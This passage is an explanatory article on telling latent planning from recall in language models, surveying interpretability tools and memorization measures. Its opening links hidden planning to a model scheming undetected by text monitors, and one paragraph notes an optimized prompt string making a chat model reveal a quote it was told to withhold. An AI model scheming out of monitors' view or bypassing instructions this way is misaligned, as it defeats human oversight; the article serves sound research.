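# Recall or planning: how to tell why a language model anticipates its later words

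## How a language model can hold a later word before writing it

A language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. Its basic training is to predict the next piece of existing text. Yet while a model is writing one word, its internal state often contains information about a word that will appear several words later. Anticipation is a neutral name for this. Researchers have found it in poems, answers to questions and computer code, but they disagree about how to explain it. The model may have already selected the later word and be choosing words that lead to it. It may be retrieving a phrase that appeared many times in its training text. Or the information that helps predict the next word may also help predict a later one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that telling these explanations apart matters for safety, because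 a model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word may take several. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the top layer, a final step converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model uses those probabilities to choose the next token, adds it to the text and runs again.

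Each layer has two parts. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's hidden state separately, and attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state at the fifth token can draw on the first four, but never on the sixth. Whatever the model computes at one token is therefore available to every later token in the layers above. The words of the prompt also stay available, so the model can often put off a computation until it needs the result. In a rhyming poem, a model could work out a rhyme word at the end of the first line and use it later, or it could retrieve the first line's last word when it reaches the rhyme.

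### Why next-token training reaches past the next token

During training, the model is given a penalty, called the loss, at every token of a real text. The less probability the model gave to the token that came next, the larger the loss. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to lower the total loss. Each term in that total measures only how well the model predicted the next token, not the one after it.

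Information about a later word can sometimes help a model predict the next one. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models the opening "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "a" or "an", depending on the noun that follows. A model that has already computed something like "accountant" can write "an". Without that information, "a" is the better guess because it is more common.

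Information about a coming rhyme usually helps a model's predictions only later in the text. At the end of a poem's first line, knowing the word that will close the second line may be little help in predicting the word that opens it. Training can still lead the model to compute this information early, because attention lets later tokens use the hidden states of earlier ones. Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₙ be the losses at the n tokens of a text. The computation at token i affects ℓᵢ and also ℓⱼ for every later token j, and training adjusts it to lower all of these losses. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) uses the name pre-caching for the case where a model computes something irrelevant to the present prediction because it may help with a later one.

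*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes circuit sharing, another way a model can come to hold information that it doesn't need for the next token. A model applies the same weights at every token, so a computation learned because it is useful at one place in a text will tend to run at other places too, including some where it doesn't help predict the next token. The presence of such information is therefore weak evidence of a plan. Pre-caching is also broader than planning, because a model can prepare a partial result for later without having settled on a particular word.

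### A nursery rhyme and a new couplet

Suppose a model has just read "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" and a line break. It will very probably continue with "How I wonder what you are", because the rhyme appears all over the web. *RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) includes the rhyme in a list of 50 famous texts. The researchers checked these texts against Llama 3 405B to confirm that they were in that model's training data. Models seem to hold such texts in reading order. Given a line of the US national anthem, GPT-4 could supply the next line but repeatedly got the previous one wrong. It succeeded when the researchers had it write out the surrounding lines first.

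Now suppose the line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright," an example from *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026). A good continuation would be "and hoped that dawn would end the night". This line has no famous continuation for the model to repeat. Studies of rhyme often have another model write the opening lines for this reason, and Hanna and Ameisen say they did so to avoid couplets from the training data.

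In both cases, a researcher may be able to read the coming rhyme, "are" or "night", from the hidden states at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. The two readings look alike, and they have four candidate explanations.

- Recall: the model stored this wording, or something very close to it, during training and is reproducing it. The later word is readable because it belongs to a familiar sequence.
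- Breadcrumbs: the model computed the information for the sake of the next word, and it happens to predict a later word too. A hidden state that registers a frightened mood, for instance, makes some next words likelier and also makes "night" a likelier ending.
- Improvisation from a visible cue: the model picks each word when its turn comes. The word "fright" is still there in the prompt, so the model can find a rhyme for it at the last moment, and the rhyme information at the line break may be an unused copy of that cue.
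- Planning: a representation of the later word forms early and causes the model to write that word. It also affects the words in between, so that they lead up to it.

Both explanations can apply to the same line. The couplet about fright is new, but poets have rhymed "fright" with "night" for centuries, and a model could recall the pair while composing everything around it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture in a simpler task. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it worked out "Texas" and from there "Austin", but it also used a direct shortcut from the question to the answer.

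Wu and colleagues tested how much breadcrumbs can account for by training a model of the GPT-2 design so that the loss at later tokens could not adjust the computation at earlier ones, which rules out deliberate pre-caching. Its average loss was 3.40, compared with 3.28 for a normally trained model and 5.33 for one that could not use earlier tokens at all. This small model could therefore get nearly all the benefit of earlier tokens from information computed for other purposes. Blocking pre-caching worsened performance more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion weights. But these results are averages over ordinary text, and a small average difference is consistent with a real effect in the few places where a later word matters a great deal, such as line endings in verse.

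Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) also documented a case of improvisation in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They traced how the small model Gemma-2-2B finished a couplet about a man and a carrot. The model combined cues about sound with cues about the theme of compulsion only at the last word, producing "habit".

### Tools for reading hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read information out of hidden states. Ma and Rui collected hidden states from the line breaks of 1,000 couplets, noted which word each model went on to write at the end of the second line, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the word from the hidden state. They tested the formula on 200 other couplets. If it predicts "night" for the couplet about fright, the hidden state contains information about the rhyme. The rhyme words lay about eight tokens past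 the line break. In ordinary prose, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than a guess from word frequencies, which suggests that predicting a word at that distance is not trivial.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final step, which turns the top hidden state into probabilities, to a hidden state from a lower layer. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the hidden state at "Tower" in layer 20 gives "France" as the top word and "Paris" as the third. The method is rough because lower layers may not store information in a form that the final step can decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) includes an example in which the logit lens yields nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer,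 does better on the same text. So when the logit lens fails to show a word, that is poor evidence that the word is absent from the hidden state.

Both methods look for a word that the researcher can already name, while sparse features offer a more open-ended inventory. The individual numbers inside a model are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is an auxiliary model that imitates one of the MLPs using a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero on any given text. It takes the MLP's input h, computes the long list z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and predicts the MLP's output as W_dec z + b_dec, where f is a simple fixed function and training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. A feature is an entry of z together with the direction in the hidden states that it contributes to. Sparse autoencoders are similar but reconstruct their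 own input instead of imitating an MLP.

Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. In the sentence about financial records, Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" active at the word "is", two words before the noun. The labels are human judgments, and a transcoder imitates the model imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues, who used a transcoder with 30 million features, said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

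### Tools for changing hidden states

In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state while the model runs to see what effect this has. Ablation, the bluntest form, removes part of that state. When Hanna and Ameisen set the "accountant" features and others like them to zero, the Qwen-3 models became less likely to write "an" where they had correctly written it before.

Steering changes what a model writes by adding a list of numbers to its hidden state. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) took the average hidden state at the end of lines that rhyme in "-ight" and subtracted the average for lines with a different rhyme. The difference is a direction that points from the other rhyme towards "-ight". They multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single token near the end of a poem's first line. Without steering, the model Gemma2 9B followed one line about a bird's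 wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which lead to "Paris" and "Rome". The researcher runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one hidden state copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now writes "Paris", that hidden state was enough to change the answer. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying from a normal run into an altered one shows which hidden states are sufficient to restore a behavior, while copying from the altered run into the normal one shows which are necessary to keep it.

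What a transplanted hidden state can show also depends on the prompt that receives it. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) moved hidden states into unrelated prompts. For example, they took one from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" and tested whether the model would then continue a generic request for information with "New York City". Success shows that the hidden state contains enough to produce the later words in an unrelated prompt, but not whether the model relied on it to produce them in the original run.

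### Present and used

Probes and lenses show what information a hidden state contains, but the model may never use that information. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but the task requires no planning. Ma and Rui raise a more specific worry about their own rhyme probes. Attention may copy the sound of "fright" into the hidden state at the line break, where a probe will find it even if no later computation uses it.

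In the largest models of all three families studied, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B used it there. Replacing the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme made Gemma switch to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, but had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models changed their rhyme when the patch was at the last word of the first line, which suggests that they were going back to the visible cue.

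Interventions also have limits. A strong enough intervention can make a model write nonsense, and a word's absence from nonsense is little evidence about whether the model had planned it. Nainani and colleagues class such cases as undecided. Interventions also don't show where a representation came from. If a model recites a nursery rhyme using an early hidden state that holds the last word, changing that state could disrupt the recitation just as it would change the ending of a new couplet. Distinguishing recall from planning therefore also requires evidence about what was in the model's training data, or about how the model behaves when the prompt changes so that the stored wording no longer fits.

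## What would count as planning and what would count as recall

Researchers use "planning" to describe different findings. Some say a model is planning if a hidden state contains information about a later word. Others also require that this information cause the model to write that word and shape the words before it. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a model plans even when they agree about everything that happens inside it.

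### Definitions that a probe can meet

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, use a definition of planning that probe results alone can satisfy. They trained probes to predict features of the whole response from the prompt's hidden states, before the model had written any of the response. These features included the response's length, the animal that would appear in a story, and the answer to a multiple-choice question that the model had to explain before answering. If a probe makes non-trivial predictions, they conclude that the model is planning its response. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) continues this usage, measuring the strength of planning by how much of the variation in later tokens a model's hidden states account for.

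Hanna and Ameisen object that this standard is too generous, since even the model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would meet it. They also repeated the story experiment. In Llama-3-8B, a probe identified the coming animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the hidden states at the end of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In each model they tested this way, fewer than one in ten replacements produced the other animal. One story continued with "a small, curious fox", but many animals can be small and curious, so nothing before "fox" is specific to a fox. The experiment doesn't rule out planning, because a model may spread the choice over several tokens and they replaced the hidden states at only one.

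Ma and Rui name both grades of evidence. A token holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than at other tokens. It is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its hidden state with one from a couplet with another rhyme often makes the model switch to that rhyme. Such a site controls the ending of the line but doesn't necessarily affect the words between the site and the ending.

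### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen's definition has two conditions that a single representation must meet. Suppose a model has processed n tokens and has a representation of some word or concept t.

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. At least one other token therefore comes first.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that licenses t, meaning words that t will fit when it arrives.

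In the sentence about financial records, "an" makes it grammatical for "accountant" to come next. The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" is a contrast. A model may already have a representation of Austin at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning, but it would be backward planning only if the Austin representation also caused the model to write "is". Hanna and Ameisen think this unlikely, because a model can predict "is" without representing which city is the capital.

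Maar and colleagues use the same two terms more loosely. Forward planning is the creation of an early representation that encodes properties of a later word, so it could encode the sound "-ight" without specifying "night". Backward planning is using that representation to produce the words in between. Planning is successful when the representation helps cause the later word and the words in between make that word more likely. A probe could therefore provide evidence of forward planning under this definition, while Hanna and Ameisen's definition always requires an intervention.

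Maar and colleagues introduced a regeneration test to measure whether the earlier words in a line make its rhyme more likely. They take the second line of a couplet, remove its last word, and give the model what remains without the first line. In one of their examples, this leaves "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model adds "trick" or another word ending in "-ick" more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes, the earlier words make the rhyme more likely even without the first line.

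Nainani and colleagues work with individual features and have two criteria. A feature is a future-token encoding of a later word if that word is among the top few tokens that the feature directly makes more likely. The other criterion is precursor influence. The researchers subtract a multiple of the feature's direction from the hidden state at an early token and let the model write on. The feature has precursor influence if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later word changes, and the later word disappears from the text. They then sort features under four labels:

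- Planning: the feature meets both criteria for a word that isn't in the prompt.
- Improvisation: the feature encodes a later word, but changing it matters only immediately before the model writes that word.
- Neither: the feature encodes no later word. It may still be important, for instance for grammar or formatting.
- Can't say: the word was already in the prompt, so the model may just be attending to it there, or the intervention turned the text into nonsense.

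These criteria require a plan to affect the next token. If a model plans to end a line with "night" but would begin it with "and" whatever the rhyme, the plan doesn't count while the model is predicting "and". The words in between only have to change, whereas Maar and colleagues' successful planning and Hanna and Ameisen's backward planning require them to suit the ending as well. The difference matters because almost any disturbance can change a word. Nainani and colleagues don't present their definitions as complete, and they list the assumptions behind them, including that subtracting a feature suppresses the concept it represents.

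*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) borrows a different standard from control engineering. A good planner looks ahead and is also "branch-aware", meaning that it keeps several plausible futures open before committing to one. The paper found that models preserve information about correct continuations that they don't go on to write. But branch-awareness doesn't reliably separate planning from recall. Several memorized texts can share an opening, so a model that is reciting could also keep several continuations open, and a model that is planning could settle on a single rhyme at once and write towards it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use their measure, which is based on the information shared between compressed hidden states, only for comparisons and not as a direct measure of planning.

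Improvised text can also look planned. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a guessing game in which a user asks a model questions over several turns and then asks which number it originally chose. The model names a number, but it may have picked one only when asked that last question. The paper uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating such an answer as evidence of an earlier choice. A reader could make the same mistake about a couplet that ends on "night", or about a model's statement that it had the rhyme in mind from the start.

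### How recall could meet the same definitions

The causal definitions separate planning from improvisation well, because an improvising model has no early representation that causes the later word. They are less good at separating planning from recall. This second claim is based on analysis rather than experiment, since the three papers the definitions come from test new couplets, short sentences and code instead of famous passages.

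Suppose a model has read "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" and its hidden state at the line break, R, identifies the nursery rhyme. If R leads the model to write the whole next line, erasing R would probably change that line's first word, change its middle words, and remove its last word, "are". Those three effects together are precursor influence. If a feature in R also makes "are" directly more likely, it would count as planning under Nainani and colleagues' criteria. R would appear to meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions too, since it causes both "are" and the words that lead to it. The line would also score extremely well on regeneration, because a model that has memorized the rhyme will supply "are" almost every time when given only "How I wonder what you". A good original line would probably score lower.

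One of Nainani and colleagues' planning cases could be recall. To sort a list of pairs by their second item, Gemma-2-2B wrote the Python code "key=lambda x: x[1]", and a feature for the final "1" was active before the model began the phrase. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead. The phrase is a standard Python idiom, and a model that had stored it as a block might behave the same way.

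Hanna and Ameisen's definition, read strictly, does exclude recitation. It requires the model to work backwards from t, so the representation of t must cause the earlier words. In recitation, R causes both "wonder" and "are", but "are" plays no part in producing "wonder". However, an intervention on R changes both words, as an intervention on a real plan would. Intervening on features reduces this problem somewhat, because a feature is narrower than a whole hidden state. Hanna and Ameisen report that their planning features seem simply to represent the word, whether or not the model is planning, so a feature for "accountant" probably doesn't stand for one memorized sentence.

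Hanna and Ameisen also consider a version of the recall objection, that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word and so write "an" without planning. They answer that models also choose the right verb in sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where a single stored unit is much less plausible. This is a good answer for the number, because the model has to work out the 1 by subtraction. It is weaker for the link between the number and the verb, because a model could easily have stored the short sequence "is 1". Hanna and Ameisen chose tasks that models had probably seen in training, because models are often better at those, and this makes stored wording harder to rule out.

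But a model may recall a passage piece by piece rather than as a unit. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that no representation of the words that trigger a memorized passage causally encodes the whole passage. Some memorized words didn't depend on the trigger at all, and the model may have produced them through its general ability to predict text. If each recited word mainly triggers the next, erasing R would have little effect on the end of the line, and the recitation would look like improvisation. So recall can look like either planning or improvisation, depending on how the model retrieves the text.

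### What a test for planning should add

If the model is planning, a researcher should be able to swap its target word for an unrelated one. If the hidden state after "She felt a sudden sense of fright" holds a plan to end on "night", replacing "night" with "spoon" should give something like "and searched the kitchen for a spoon". If the state only points to a stored line, the swap should not work, because the model has no stored line that begins this way and ends in "spoon". The replacement must not come from another famous text. Copying in a hidden state from "Mary had a little lamb" could make the model recite that rhyme, which would change the ending and the words before it without any planning.

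Psychologists use a similar method to tell goal-directed actions from habits. They change the value of an outcome and see whether the behavior changes too, as a goal-directed action typically does. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that when the change in value is inadequate, researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits. A failed swap in a language model can similarly hide a plan, because the intervention may have been too weak, or in the wrong place, to change it.

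The words in between should also be rebuilt to fit the new target. Let c be the words the model originally wrote between the line break and the last word, and c′ the words it writes after the swap from t to t′. Backward planning predicts that

P(t′ | c′) > P(t′ | c),

where P is the probability the model gives to the last word when it sees only those words, with no first line and no intervention. "And searched the kitchen for a" should make "spoon" more likely than "and hoped that dawn would end the" does. A model that recites a fixed line and then has a foreign word forced on it at the end would fail this comparison.

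The result should be new text, and the check for novelty has to cover the words that lead up to the target. When Hanna and Ameisen steered a model towards "night" in the middle of a simple story, it wrote that a girl "saw a cat in the night". The sentence may well be new, but the words leading up to "night" are part of a stock phrase, "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suggest, with what they describe as rather high uncertainty, that models may plan for a word by boosting common phrases that end in it. A match with the training data isn't proof of recall either. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divide memorized text into recitation of passages that occur many times in training, reconstruction of text that is inherently predictable, and recollection of text that is neither. A model could reproduce a predictable sequence, such as a run of even numbers,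 without having stored that particular copy.

Finally, success shouldn't depend on how often the wording occurred in training. It may still depend on how often the task occurred. Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning sooner for common tasks, and a model that has seen few poems may plan rhymes badly. A test should therefore keep the task the same and vary the wording, for example by checking whether the model writes "an" correctly before both common and rare job titles. If it does so only before titles that often follow "an" in the training data, stored pairs are the simpler explanation. Even a model that plans may do somewhat worse with rare words, because it may not know them well.

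### Planning with stored material

One could reply that planning also draws on stored material, so it differs from recall only in degree. Research on people gives this view some support. *Models of Language and Multiword Expressions* argues that a strict division between looking up stored words and combining them by rule doesn't account for how people use language. *The productive processing of formulaic sequences by second language learners in writing* proposes a model in which a writer retrieves a set phrase or assembles one from scratch, then inserts it whole or alters it to fit.

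Stored sequences can also serve goals. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker, for whom putting the teabag in the pot, adding water and pouring have merged into a single action. Once the person selects it, the steps follow automatically. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions. When the outcome of one sequence lost its value, the rats performed that sequence less, so the sequence as a whole was goal-directed, although the individual actions in it looked habitual because they didn't respond to the change.

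Storage does come in degrees, as the reply says, but planning and recall still lead to different predictions. A model may retrieve "in the night" as a block but choose that block because of its last word. Steering can test this. When Hanna and Ameisen steered towards "dream", models often wrote "recurring dream" or "American dream". Both phrases are familiar, but the target word influenced which one appeared. In a recited nursery rhyme, the model selects the passage as a whole, so changing the last word should not change the phrase leading up to it. Researchers therefore need to specify which stretch of text they are calling planned or recalled.

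### What each explanation predicts

Wu and colleagues' definition of "breadcrumbs" overlaps with planning, since it would include "accountant" features that help a model write "an". They define the term by why a model computes information, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's conditions concern what that information does. To keep the explanations separate, the table uses "breadcrumbs" only for shared cues, such as a frightened mood, that make several words more likely without representing one of them as the ending. The predictions for recall assume that the model retrieves the rhyme as a unit, except where an entry mentions word-by-word recall. In the couplet, the model could recall only the familiar pair "fright" and "night".

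| Test | Recall | Breadcrumbs | Improvisation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare familiar and new wording | Nursery rhyme: success depends on exposure to the text. Couplet: the pair may be familiar, but the line is not. | Success depends on how predictable the text is. | Success depends on knowing rhymes, for both texts. | The model can lead up to a rhyme in the couplet as well as in familiar text. |
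| Probe the line break | Nursery rhyme: the probe finds "are". Couplet: it may find "night" through the pair. | The probe finds the ending only as far as the mood or topic predicts it. | The probe may find a rhyme sound copied from "star" or "fright". | The probe finds the later word or its sound. |
| Change "star" to "moon", or "fright" to "fear" | Nursery rhyme: the model may still end on "are". Couplet: it may use a familiar rhyme for "fear". | The ending shifts only if the mood or topic does. | The model finds a new rhyme, with little preparation for it. | The model finds a new rhyme and writes new words leading up to it. |
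| Erase the information at the line break | Nursery rhyme: the whole line fails, or little changes if recall runs word by word. Couplet: the rhyme may change, but the words before it need not. | The next word suffers, and the ending may drift. | The ending survives, because the model can return to the visible cue. | The ending changes, along with words before it. |
| Swap in "spoon" as the target | Nursery rhyme: the old line returns, or "spoon" appears without preparation. Couplet: the same lack of preparation. | Neither line leads up to "spoon". | An early swap has no effect on either line. | Both lines lead up to "spoon". |
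| Regenerate the last word without the first line | Nursery rhyme: "are" almost every time. Couplet: "night" about as often as chance. | "Night" beats chance only if the theme suggests it. | The same as for breadcrumbs. | "Night" beats chance because the line prepares for it. |

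## Measuring whether a text was memorized

To use these predictions, a researcher has to know whether the wording of a prompt or answer was in the model's training data. This is easy to judge for a nursery rhyme, but a line that looks new may repeat something from the web. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorized a text if its weights store the text in some form, and extraction happens when the model reproduces that text in its output. Researchers usually measure memorization through extraction, so they can miss text that a model has stored but doesn't produce.

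### Completing a text from its opening

The standard test gives a model the start of a training text and checks whether it continues word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if there is a string p such that

|p| = k, the training data contain p followed directly by s, and f(p) = s.

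Here f(p) is the model's continuation of p under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with k = 4, counting each word as a token.

In their main tests, s was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. A model with 6 billion weights reproduced 33% of the test sequences from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450 tokens. They deliberately included many repeated texts in the sample, so these rates don't apply to the training data as a whole. The first line of a couplet has only about eight tokens, so a model that fails to recite a poem from that line may still have memorized the poem.

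Greedy decoding can also miss memorized text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, one of a family of models with public training data. The model's top choice was correct for 36 tokens in a row, but the correct next token ranked second, so the greedy output diverged from the text from there on. When the model sampled each token from its 40 most probable choices, it produced the whole text 16.2% of the time.

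Hayes and colleagues therefore count success over many attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, a text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable when

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p.

With q = 0.162, the text appears after about six attempts on average, and 17 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers can find q without running any attempts by feeding the model the text and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive token.

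### Training with and without the text

A model can also complete a text because the text is easy to predict. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, address this by comparing models that had a text x in their training data with models that did not:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S].

S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on it, M is the model's score on x, and E is the average over many such models. The score is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. If models trained with x get 90% of its tokens right and models trained without it get 35%, counterfactual memorization is 0.55. ("Counterfactual" refers here to a change in the training data. A counterfactual prompt changes the prompt and leaves the model alone.)

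Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. An announcement written in capital letters scored 0.65 for memorization. Two articles about stock options, almost identical apart from the company and the numbers, scored only about 0.036, because models not trained on one such article had still been trained on many others like it.

"Twinkle, twinkle, little star" would probably score close to zero, because removing one copy leaves all the others, and models trained with and without that copy would recite the rhyme equally well. A low score therefore doesn't rule out recall. To measure memorization of the rhyme, a researcher would have to remove every copy, and training hundreds of large models this way is impractical.

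### Prompts shorter than the text

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, look for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a text y. The prompt, x*, can be gibberish. The adversarial compression ratio is

ACR = |y| / |x*|,

where the bars count tokens, and a ratio above 1 counts as memorization. They found a four-token prompt for the 12-token line "To be or not to be, that is the question", which gives a ratio of 3. The idea is that if a short prompt yields a longer text, the rest of the information must come from the model's weights.

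Pythia-1.4B passed this test on almost half of a set of famous quotes, but on no random strings and no sentences from news articles published after its training. The test can also find text that a model has been told to withhold. Llama-2-7B-chat refused to give a famous quote when told not to, but adding a short optimized string to the prompt made it produce the quote.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 13B on a remark that it could not have memorized, because the basketball player Jalen Brunson made it in 2026, long after the model was trained. They found a 22-token prompt that produced the 23-token remark, which gives a ratio of text length to prompt length of 1.05. A well-known hockey quote, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", scored 1.21. Their criterion for success was slightly looser than the one originally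 used with this ratio, and the prompt for Brunson's remark reused several of its words, but a ratio just above 1 is still weak evidence of memorization. A simple rule can also produce a very high ratio, as when a short request to count to 1,000 yields thousands of tokens.

### Allowing for predictable text

Cooper and colleagues argue that any test of memorization must also be run on similar text that the model has never seen, for comparison. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from articles dated after its training. Given a 50-token prompt from each passage, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens in 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. So predictability accounts for about 24% of the apparent memorization. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

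The second line of a couplet is about as long as those 10-token continuations, so an exact match on one line says little by itself. For a single text, Cooper and colleagues calculate

p = (1 + c) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of unseen control texts and c is the number of controls to which the model gives at least as high a probability as it gives the text being tested. With 99 control couplets, two of which do as well as the couplet in question, p is 0.03. A small p is evidence of memorization, provided that the controls really are similar and unseen. A large p doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized the text, since another prompt might bring it out.

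### Searching the training data

When the training data are public, a researcher can search them for the text directly. The search engine Infini-gram does this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program can count them without reading the whole corpus. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, marks the stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in the training data of the institute's OLMo models.

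Finding a phrase in the training data shows only that the model had the chance to memorize it. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) used infini-gram to compare token frequencies in memorized and unmemorized sequences. Memorized sequences tended to have higher frequencies, but the two groups overlapped considerably.

Studies of n-gram novelty measure the share of an output's n-token sequences that are absent from the training data. The result depends heavily on n, because a new line can consist largely of shorter sequences that are in the training data. If we count words instead of tokens, "and hoped that dawn would end the night" contains six three-word sequences. If three of them appear in the training data, novelty is 50% at n = 3, but it may be 100% at n = 8.

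Exact search also misses near-duplicates. A search for "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" won't find a copy without commas. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) allowed up to five token edits between an output and the original, but still missed some clearly memorized passages because their punctuation and formatting differed.

The Apertus developers tried to prevent memorization by leaving some tokens of each text out of the training loss. A formula decided whether to leave out each token based on the 50 tokens before it, so a token left out of one copy of a text could be included in another copy with different formatting. Poetry is especially exposed to this problem because websites break its lines differently. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports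 that the method worked for nearly all of 10,672 test passages. The 22 passages that the models reproduced most closely were all from canonical works, such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which also appeared repeatedly elsewhere in the training data.

Exact search also misses memorized templates. Many short Wikipedia articles contain a sentence of the form "[place] is an unincorporated community in [county]." If a model writes this sentence about an invented place, a search for the full sentence finds nothing, even though the model may have memorized everything except the names. To catch such cases, a researcher has to search for the fixed words and allow any text where the names go.

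### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

Prashanth and colleagues applied their three categories to Pythia, using a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation. They counted a memorized sequence as recited if it occurred more than five times in the training data. They counted the rest as reconstructed if the text was predictable and recollected if it was not. A memorized paragraph from a single obscure web page would be recollected.

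Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the categories correspond to different processes in the model. They trained classifiers to identify a sequence's category from the model's attention weights, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones. The classifiers scored 64.7 out of 100 on their worst category. With a simpler division into guessed text (whose continuation the model could largely infer from the prompt), recalled text and non-memorized text, they scored at least 89 on every category. Three categories are easier to tell apart than four, but the simpler division still scored higher after an adjustment for this. Recollection did not stand out as a separate process.

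*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) did find that training preserves recited and recollected text differently. Updates from other training data tended to undo what Pythia had learned about recited passages, which may be why those passages needed repetition, but affected recollected passages much less. The two findings are compatible, because a model could retain two passages for different reasons and still retrieve them in the same way.

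Both lines of work start from sequences that meet the 32-token threshold, but this threshold can include text that a model is guessing and exclude text that it has memorized almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues found that about 75% of the memorized sequences in their Pythia sample were structural text, such as code and mathematics, compared with 44% to 49% for OLMo 3. Eichin and colleagues left code out of their study because it often contained boilerplate, standard wording that programmers repeat from file to file. They also couldn't reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences on an existing list of extractable text, probably because small numerical differences between computers changed an occasional token.

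### How much models memorize

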